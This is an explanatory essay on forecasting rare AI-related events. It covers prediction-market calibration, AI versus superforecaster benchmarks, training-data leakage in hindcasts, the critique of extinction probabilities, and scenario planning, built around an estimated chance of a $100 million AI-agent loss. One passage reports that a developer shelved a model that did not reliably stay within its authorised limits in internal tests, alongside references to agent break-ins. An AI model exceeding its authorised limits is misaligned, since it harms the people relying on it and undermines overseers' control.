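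A method can also be tested on the same kind of event in other places. A researcher can fit a model of civil wars to half the world's countries and test it on the other half, keeping neighbours that fought in the same war in the same half. A method for AI agents can similarly be tested on other technologies. The 8% came from a method that takes the rate of large software failures, guesses the new technology's share of them and adjusts for growth in use. A researcher could apply it to 30 earlier technologies in each of ten years, using only what people knew at the time. If those 300 forecasts were independent, they would be enough to distinguish a method that should give 8% from one that should give 1%. Distinguishing 8% from 4% would take about 740.

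Questions about elections, prices and sport are the most plentiful substitutes for questions about rare AI-related events. They test the forecaster more than the method, and success on them may not carry over to rare events. The weather model FourCastNet, for example, did well on ordinary weather but failed on storms stronger than any in its training data.

### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts of something closer to a rare outcome, a change in usually stable conditions such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie. Specialists and generalists had made the forecasts in 1988 and 1997, judging whether such changes would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years.

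Specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at forecasting borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the topics where expertise had not helped with shorter forecasts. So knowledge of a subject can improve forecasts of rare changes decades ahead, but only in some subjects, and shorter forecasts give some idea of which ones.

The researchers also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, presumably because they had given that outcome a higher probability. It would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Few countries have joined the nuclear powers since 1988 (India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006), so one more or one fewer can change a comparison like this considerably.

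This is probably the most relevant of the human track records for rare AI outcomes, because the researchers chose events with low base rates and waited to see whether they happened. But specialists can follow the signs that a nuclear weapons programme leaves over several years, whereas an AI agent can cause damage in an afternoon. The specialists' success with slow processes is therefore weak evidence that AI experts can foresee sudden accidents.

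### A million market forecasts

In October 2026 the journal PNAS published a much larger test. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a team led by Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University examined 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. On the first three, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents on the dollar is a 30% forecast. Metaculus collects probabilities directly. The forecasts covered 12 subject areas over ten years and were made from hours to years ahead.

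Overall, events given a certain probability happened about that often. This was already true a quarter of the way through a contract's life. Forecasts became more accurate as the deadline approached, mainly because people got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

Calibration alone doesn't show that a forecasting method has skill. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, comments on the markets' calibration that one "can't beat that", and the team that studied the markets also found them clearly more accurate than a coin toss and several other benchmarks. But a coin toss is very easy to beat when events are rare, and only a comparison with the base rate would show skill.

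The averages also hide errors in the areas closest to this subject. The platforms' probabilities were too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for those involving elections. In Globes' *החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות*, the interviewer tells Gilead that security events priced at 75% happened only about 63% of the time. Gilead adds that 80% of the questions were about sport and economics, so good overall calibration mostly reflects those two subjects.

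When Gilead's team looked more closely at war and peace, they found that people were more accurate about bad events than about good ones. He suspects that people expected peace because they wanted it. Lowering every forecast about conflict by the average error might therefore make the forecasts of war worse. His explanation suggests that it would also be a mistake to lower every market price for an AI accident on the assumption that people exaggerate disasters.

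Good calibration overall doesn't show that prices of a few cents are reliable. If events priced at 2% happen 1% of the time, the error is only one percentage point and would barely show on a chart, yet the price is twice what it should be. Traders may also have little reason to push such prices lower. Globes mentions a Polymarket contract, priced at 4 cents, on whether the United States would admit that aliens exist. A trader who is certain it won't can bet 96 cents to win 4, a return of about 4.2%. If the answer is a year away and the platform pays no interest on the stake, a savings account might pay as much. Gamblers on horse races also tend to overpay for long shots. For events with a chance of 1% or less, a market price is probably better read as a rough upper limit than as an estimate.

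### AI models against superforecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly tests AI models and people on questions about events that have not happened yet. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with its best human forecasters. De Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that this means the two were statistically indistinguishable. He works with an AI forecasting company and had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. Harford reports in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟* that superforecasters scored 68.9 on the benchmark's accuracy index, the best specialised AI system 68.8 and members of the public 62.8.

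Other live tests gave broadly similar results. An AI system won the summer Metaculus Cup in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier the gap had been about 20 points. Four of the professionals still did better than every individual bot.

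These results are much weaker evidence about rare events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, and these lean towards the shortest horizons and questions generated from datasets. Good Judgment has an interest in this argument because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the point is fair. Averaging over all questions also hides errors in small probabilities. If a tenth of the questions had a true probability of 1%, a system that said 3% on all of them would worsen its average Brier score by only 0.00004.

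AI systems may also rely on market prices that would not exist for a rare outcome. Half of a ForecastBench score comes from questions taken from forecasting platforms. *The copier line* analyses 423,396 resolved forecasts on such questions and finds that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market price. None scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. It also describes a model whose predictions followed the prices it was shown almost exactly. A system can score well by slightly adjusting a good price, but few traders will have carefully priced a question like the one in the worked example.

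### When the model already knows the answer

ForecastBench avoids old questions because a language model may have learned the outcome in training, or may find it through a search engine. This makes hindcasting harder with a language model than with a formula, which a person can test by withholding the later data.

Leakage is most damaging when events are rare, because a model is likely to have memorized a famous disaster. Suppose a hindcast contains 100 questions about possible accidents, of which two happened. A model with no skill gives each a 2% probability and has a Brier score of 0.0196. If it has memorized one of the accidents and gives that one 90%, its score falls to 0.0101, an apparent skill of 48% that comes entirely from one memorized event.

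Paleka and colleagues warn that a model's training data may include events after the cutoff date its developer states. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023, and its responses denied any knowledge of later events. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date for that month's meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing the visit in October. The researchers suggest testing only on events from several months after the stated cutoff, or from after the model's release.

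Search is harder to control because websites change their pages without changing the dates on them, and today's search engines rank old pages using what people have since learned. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, though it became famous only with COVID-19. Searching only an archive with reliable dates removes most of the obvious leaks, but removing the ranking bias requires an older or simpler search method, which may find less.

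The way questions are selected can also reveal their answers. Suppose that in 2028 someone tests a model only on questions that have already resolved, and one of them is "Will an AI agent cause a $100 million loss by the end of 2035?" The answer must be yes, because a no could not be known until the end of 2035. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published benchmark and at least 10% in another. Testers can avoid it by including only questions for which either answer could be known by the time of the test.

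Test questions written afterwards from news reports are biased, because newspapers rarely report accidents that did not happen. For rare events, this makes the outcome look far more common than it was. In one benchmark built this way, simple classifiers also got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right by relying on shortcuts in the questions.

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang et al., 2026) is one of the more careful hindcasts. It uses 1,568 resolved Polymarket events and 18.8 million dated news articles. At each forecast date, a model can search only articles dated up to that day. Events that began and ended between June 2025 and February 2026 are for training, and those from March to May 2026 are for testing. The researchers dropped events that crossed the boundary. All 12 models tested improved when they could search for news, but all still did worse than the market prices at the time.

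However, the way the benchmark's questions were selected makes it unsuitable for rare events. To avoid trivial questions, it excludes those where the market was already nearly certain of the outcome that occurred. A question priced at 1% would therefore be removed if the event did not happen, which is the usual result, but could stay if it did. This rule is sensible for comparing models on uncertain questions, but a model that learned from the remaining questions would greatly overestimate 1% risks.

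Developers can introduce artificial skill even when no answers leak. According to Hindustan Times, AI forecasting companies give their bots snapshots of past data, change the instructions and run the same questions again. After 50 rounds, the best-scoring instructions have benefited from luck, as the best of 40 useless rainfall predictors does. This may be one reason why, as *AI forecasting in 2026* notes, most claims that bots match the best humans came from tests on old questions, and nobody had reliably reproduced those results in large live tests.

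A forecaster who wants to use an AI model on the worked question can adjust the model's instructions using one set of past events, then test the final version once on another. The cleaner test is to record the model's forecasts now for a few hundred smaller agent losses, outages and break-ins in 2027, across many companies and causes, and score them against the base rate when the year ends.

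## When the past is a poor guide to AI outcomes

Anyone who tests a forecasting method on past events assumes that the future will work in much the same way. That assumption is less safe for AI than for most subjects, because the systems, the number of people using them and the precautions around them can all change within months. So far, forecasters have badly underestimated what AI systems would learn to do, but they have mostly been right that disasters would not happen.

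### The record so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
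|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' predictions would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But the same rapid progress in language models led to all four, so the forecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

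Both groups overestimated progress in two other technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

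Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

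Some specific fears about AI have also failed to come true. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Such cases are only a weak reason for caution about predicting disaster, because a harm with a 10% chance of happening usually doesn't happen.

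Forecasts of when AI will match humans have changed greatly. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND, the median date in a large survey of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between 2022 and 2023. Some people have moved their forecasts later, including Daniel Kokotajlo, the well-known scenario *AI 2027*'s lead author, who changed his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. An older analysis of 95 such predictions found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts.

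People can also overestimate AI's usefulness while underestimating its test scores. The RAND review describes a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A forecaster who expects AI to pass harder tests than most people think should not assume that its effects, good or bad, will arrive equally fast.

### A proof that forecasters thought unlikely

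The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal AI system had solved one by proving that the equations for fluid flow can break down.

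Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved, though "not without controversy". NDTV Profit's *What's Navier-Stokes?* was more careful, reporting that OpenAI would not claim the prize and that mathematicians still had to verify the result. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step, which makes an ordinary error much less likely. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem the Clay Mathematics Institute posed. The institute's rules also require a published proof to stand for two years and win general acceptance, so no proof announced in September 2026 could earn the prize before late 2028.

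Whether the 5% forecast failed depends on how the question defined "solve". The question resolves yes if an announcement with a computer-checked proof is enough, but it could only resolve no if it required the institute's acceptance in 2026. Even a yes would not be strong evidence of poor forecasting, because events given a 5% chance should happen about once in 20 forecasts.

This miss looks worse alongside the earlier ones, which were all in the same direction. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" for this reason, though he notes that some experts see no problem to explain. OpenAI's staff were surprised too. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the company's researcher Noam Brown as saying of the six remaining problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any". The model began training only in late August, probably after the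 forecasters gave their 5% estimate.

### The case against a probability of extinction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody can give a useful probability that AI will cause human extinction. They consider three ways to justify such a number and reject them all. They republished the essay in autumn 2026, when these probabilities were getting much more public attention.

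One way to estimate the probability of a rare outcome is to count similar past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor say that how well this works depends on the question. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on its data, which is good enough for setting premiums. Political events are harder to forecast this way, and extinction caused by AI is harder still. People have compared it with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is what the estimate mainly depends on.

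Forecasters can also calculate a probability from a model of how the event would happen. In a Sherlock Holmes story, for example, a thief is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Holmes can state an exact probability of catching him because he knows how the thief will behave. Astronomers can do something similar for asteroid impacts, which follow known physical laws. There is no comparable theory of how AI would cause extinction.

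When past cases are a poor guide, forecasters have to rely on judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a probability can be only a guess, but that people tend to trust it because most probabilities they see come from a tested method. If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence. They think a government should likewise justify a forecast to its citizens before using it to restrict what they can do, for example by banning the open release of AI models. They don't object to such forecasts in research or private decisions, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AI.

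The most common reply is that a decision implies a probability whether or not anyone states one. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The precaution is worth buying, on average, if that chance is above 0.2%, so a government that rejects it purely on cost is acting as if the chance were lower. If credible estimates run from 0.4% to 3%, the government should buy the precaution whichever estimate is right. But if the precaution costs $10 billion, the cutoff rises to 2%, which is inside that range, and the decision depends on which estimate is right.

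This reply shows that refusing to state a number doesn't avoid the problem, but not that any particular number deserves trust. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification also applies to doing nothing, because people harmed by an AI accident could object that the government had relied on a controversial belief that AI was safe.

Another reply is that people can forecast smaller harms and check the results. Harford is sceptical of people exchanging personal probabilities of doom, but sees an advantage in the Forecasting Research Institute's weekly AI forecasts, which also cover much smaller losses that people can observe. This works well for outcomes like the one in the worked question, but it has so far done little to settle the argument about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions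 and their estimates of long-term risks. Some later questions may separate the groups better. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

Another reply is that the disagreement is useful because it shows which assumptions matter. If two people disagree only because one expects AI agents to control power grids by 2030, they know what to watch. But when people's forecasts differ by a factor of ten or more and they cannot say which observation would change their minds, the disagreement supports Narayanan and Kapoor's position more than it weakens it.

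Their argument is convincing for extinction, and a government should not base a costly policy on one such number alone. The argument is much weaker for less extreme outcomes. They accept that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, and a $100 million loss caused by software is much more like past events than extinction is.

### Rates that change

The 8% estimate for the worked question allows for growth in the use of agents but assumes that the risk per unit of use stays the same. If that risk doubled in 2027, perhaps because companies gave agents access to more valuable systems, the estimate would rise from 8.4% to 15.5%. If it halved, the estimate would fall to 4.4%.

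The difference grows quickly with time. If the use of agents keeps doubling every year until 2031 and the risk per unit stays constant, the same model gives a 74% chance of at least one $100 million loss from 2027 to 2031. If the risk per unit instead halves every year, starting in 2027, the chance is 19%. The record of 2023 to 2026 contains no $100 million losses and is compatible with both assumptions.

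*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a similar weakness in models of AI-assisted attacks. Most of these models cover one likely attack against one assumed defence, although attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month. A model can include how each side reacts, but each reaction adds quantities to estimate. The paper notes that going from five quantities to ten raises the number of possible correlations between them from ten to 45.

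A forecaster can use a simple model that forecasts the amount of use and the risk per use separately. Short forecasts are more reliable than long ones because the rates have less time to change. For a question about 2031, the forecaster should present at least two scenarios rather than an average that hides their differences.

### Forecasts and incidents that change behaviour

A forecast about AI can change what people do, and so affect the outcome it predicts. The RAND review gives the example of Moore's Law, originally an observation that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling regularly. The forecast that this would continue came true partly because chipmakers used it to plan, each believing that it would fall behind its rivals if it did not keep up.

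A warning can lead people to prevent the harm it describes, which makes it hard to judge afterwards how likely the harm was. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Perhaps the repairs prevented a disaster, but countries that had spent much less also had few problems, so people still disagree about how serious the danger was.

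Incidents can also change behaviour. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported another pause, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The break-ins are evidence that agents are dangerous, but they also led to precautions that may make 2027 safer. A forecaster who considers the evidence of danger but not the precautions will probably overestimate the risk.

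News can also speed up events. The Pioneer reported that OpenAI set its model to work on the Millennium problems on 1 September, after rumours that somebody had solved two of them. Someone forecasting in June would have needed to foresee both the new model and the rumours.

One remedy is to make the forecast conditional on what people do. Instead of a single 8%, the forecaster could give 8% if developers keep their current limits on agents and 4% if new limits halve agents' opportunity to do damage. A year without such an outcome then counts only towards the forecast whose condition was met.

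Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as causal claims. A large loss might be more likely in years when a developer pauses training, because developers pause when they have found something dangerous. That would not mean that pauses cause accidents. Alexander makes the same point about elections and the economy. If voters throw out a government because of a recession, the recession may well continue under the new government, which did not cause it.

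AI models may eventually help by forecasting hundreds of combinations of conditions, which would take people far too long. But about a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study the problem. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do in the real world.

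### Events that leave no observers

Nobody could find human extinction in the historical record, because nobody would survive to study it. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this makes the record misleadingly reassuring, an effect they called the anthropic shadow.

Suppose some danger has either a 1% or a 0.1% chance of killing everyone each year, and 80 years have passed without it doing so. The chance of surviving that long is 45% at the higher rate and 92% at the lower one. Survival would therefore ordinarily count as evidence for the lower rate, by about two to one. According to the anthropic shadow argument, this inference is mistaken because anyone able to make it must live in a world that survived, whatever the rate was, so survival is not evidence for either rate.

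Critics, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas, reply that survival is still evidence. Suppose 1,000 people each play Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chambered revolver, and another 1,000 play with five. About 833 people in the first group survive, and about 167 in the second. A survivor who doesn't know which group they were in should think it five times as likely that their gun held one bullet as five, even though they couldn't have considered the question if they had died.

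The critics seem to have the stronger argument about this example. Defenders can answer that other people could have watched the game and counted the dead, but nobody could watch the end of humanity. Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, so a forecaster might give long survival some weight as evidence, but less than usual.

Evidence that does not depend on anyone having survived is better where it is available. The Moon's craters, for instance, record large impacts in this part of the solar system, including ones that would have ended human life if they had hit the Earth. AI has no equivalent, but near misses and smaller accidents can be observed whether or not the anthropic shadow argument is correct. The anthropic shadow does not affect the worked question, because many people would survive a $100 million loss and could report it.

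A much more common problem is that the record is too short to include a rare event. A 100-year record has a 90% chance of missing a flood that happens once in 1,000 years on average, even though survivors could report such a flood. Goodwin and Wright warn that people may then treat the missing event as impossible.

### Rival reference classes

People can reasonably put the same event in several classes. Before 2015, no country had left the eurozone, so a Greek exit had no exact precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who suggests the exit could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. These kinds of events happen at very different rates.

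The choice of comparison matters even more for extinction caused by AI. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, which is encouraging if AI is one more new technology. But if AI is more like the arrival of a more capable species, the record is alarming, because the Neanderthals and the other human species still alive when modern humans spread all disappeared afterwards. Each comparison assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether AI will remain a tool or become a rival.

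There is no neutral rule for choosing among reference classes. A narrow class resembles the event more closely but contains fewer cases, while a broad class may mix events with different causes. Forecasters who average several classes must still choose how to weight them, and they can shift the average by adding another class.

A forecaster can reduce the risk of relying on a poor reference class by listing the candidate classes before calculating any rates, and by giving a reason to think that each one shares a cause with the event. Testing which kind of class worked best for earlier technologies also helps. If every remaining class leads to the same decision, the choice between them does not matter. Otherwise, the forecaster should report each estimate separately and explain what someone would have to believe to use it.

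### Six causes of poor calibration

Goodwin and Wright reached similar conclusions about rare events in general, long before the current arguments about AI. They identified six reasons why people's probabilities for such events are often wrong. The table gives an example of each, mostly from their paper, and shows how each can affect the worked question.

| Cause | Example | In the worked question |
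|---|---|---|
| Too few similar cases | The Gulf Stream stopping within 20 years | No agent is known to have caused a $100 million loss |
| Cases that are out of date or include no extreme events | Records from before a system changed | Early agents had little access to valuable systems |
| The wrong statistical model | The 1987 stock market crash, which a normal distribution makes practically impossible | A curve that makes large losses too rare |
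| Mistaken beliefs about causes | A correlation that holds only under past conditions | Treating the rise in reported incidents as an effect of AI capability |
| Biased judgment | Over 80% of entrepreneurs rating their chance of success at 70% or more, when as few as 33% of new businesses survive | Giving too much weight to the vivid break-ins of 2026 |
| A view of the problem that is too narrow | Bankers who overlooked the danger in risky mortgages before 2008 | Watching for break-ins when the loss comes from an agent with permission to trade |

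More data or a better formula can help with the first three. The last is the hardest to fix, because people don't notice what they have left out. Delphi is the only forecasting method Goodwin and Wright reviewed that even partly addresses it, because its participants can see each other's reasons. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate judgments in 12 of 16 studies and less accurate in two. In one experiment, people who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only numbers, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. Organisers of AI surveys should ask for reasons as well as probabilities, even though this takes longer.

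Expert judgment is not always reliable. Goodwin and Wright describe a review in which experts judged well in six studies and poorly in nine. Experts did better when the task was part of their normal work and they could learn from the results. Life insurance underwriters, who may wait 20 years to discover a mistake, were not much better than lay people. Forecasters have not yet had any such feedback on AI catastrophes.

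### Planning with scenarios

Scenario planning avoids probabilities. Participants list what could affect their organisation, group the items by cause, and pick the two groups that are most uncertain and would matter most. They imagine two outcomes for each group, combine these into four scenarios, and write a story about how each scenario could come about. Finally, they check how their plans would work in all four.

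Suppose a hospital group is deciding whether to let AI agents order drugs and schedule operations. It might choose these two uncertainties.

| | Staff notice a fault within minutes | Staff notice a fault after weeks |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospitals use many different agents** | One hospital loses a morning's appointments | One hospital orders the wrong doses for a month |
| **Most hospitals use the same agent** | Hospitals across the country stop operating for a day | Hospitals across the country run short of the same drug |

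Paper schedules would help in the left-hand column, and monthly stock checks would help in the right-hand column. A second supplier of agents would help most in the bottom row. The hospital can work this out without estimating how likely any of the four stories is.

An accurate forecast can be insufficient. Harford retells a story in which planners at a mainframe manufacturer carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want. They did not ask whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles, which mattered much more to the company.

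There is little evidence that scenario planning works. In their 2010 paper, Goodwin and Wright describe a workshop that one of them ran for the mortgage business of a large European bank a few months before the American mortgage crisis. None of the directors mentioned anything that could lead to such a crisis, and the bank was considering buying more of the risky loans. Goodwin and Wright found only one study of whether scenario planning improves a company's results. It covered 22 water companies and 25 technology consultancies, too few for them to draw even tentative conclusions.

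An organisation can try to make its scenarios less conventional by inviting outsiders with very different views, or by starting from the worst result it can imagine and working backwards to what might cause it. It can also ask one group to attack another group's plan. Sincere critics produce better thinking than people pretending to disagree, but their colleagues tend to dislike them.

Scenarios also can't show how much to spend. The hospital group could afford paper schedules, stock checks and a second supplier, but a government can't prepare for every story someone finds plausible. Calling a story "plausible" is a rough judgment that its probability is high enough to bother with. An organisation can act on scenarios alone where it can limit its losses cheaply, for instance by capping what an agent may spend, but it still needs at least a rough probability for anything expensive.

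### Keeping the assumptions up to date

The RAND review, which language models largely drafted under its researchers' direction, recommends using AGI forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, without relying on a precise date. According to the review, growth in computing power and investment is a fairly reliable signal, while specific dates are unreliable. The review also recommends choosing in advance which events should make people reconsider their plans, such as an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help.

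*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, recommends using several models with different assumptions. If their estimates of a risk differ but the same precaution reduces it most in all of them, a decision-maker can still act. The paper also suggests testing parts of a model when nobody can test the whole. For example, an experiment can measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers, but not how often a catastrophe will follow.

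Most of the experts thought that people should update a risk model when the evidence changes, instead of only on fixed dates. That requires a list of the assumptions behind each number. For the 8.4% estimate, the list might begin like this:

| Current assumption | What should prompt a review | Estimate for 2027 if the assumption changed |
|---|---|---|
| The use of agents doubles in 2027 | Companies report that use is tripling | 12% |
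| Ordinary software failures cost outsiders $100 million about once a year | Insurers count three such failures a year | 19% |
| Agents keep their current access to important systems | New limits halve their opportunity to do damage | 4.4% |

The second row deserves attention first because it has the largest effect on the estimate, its current figure is only a guess, and insurers may already have the records to improve it.
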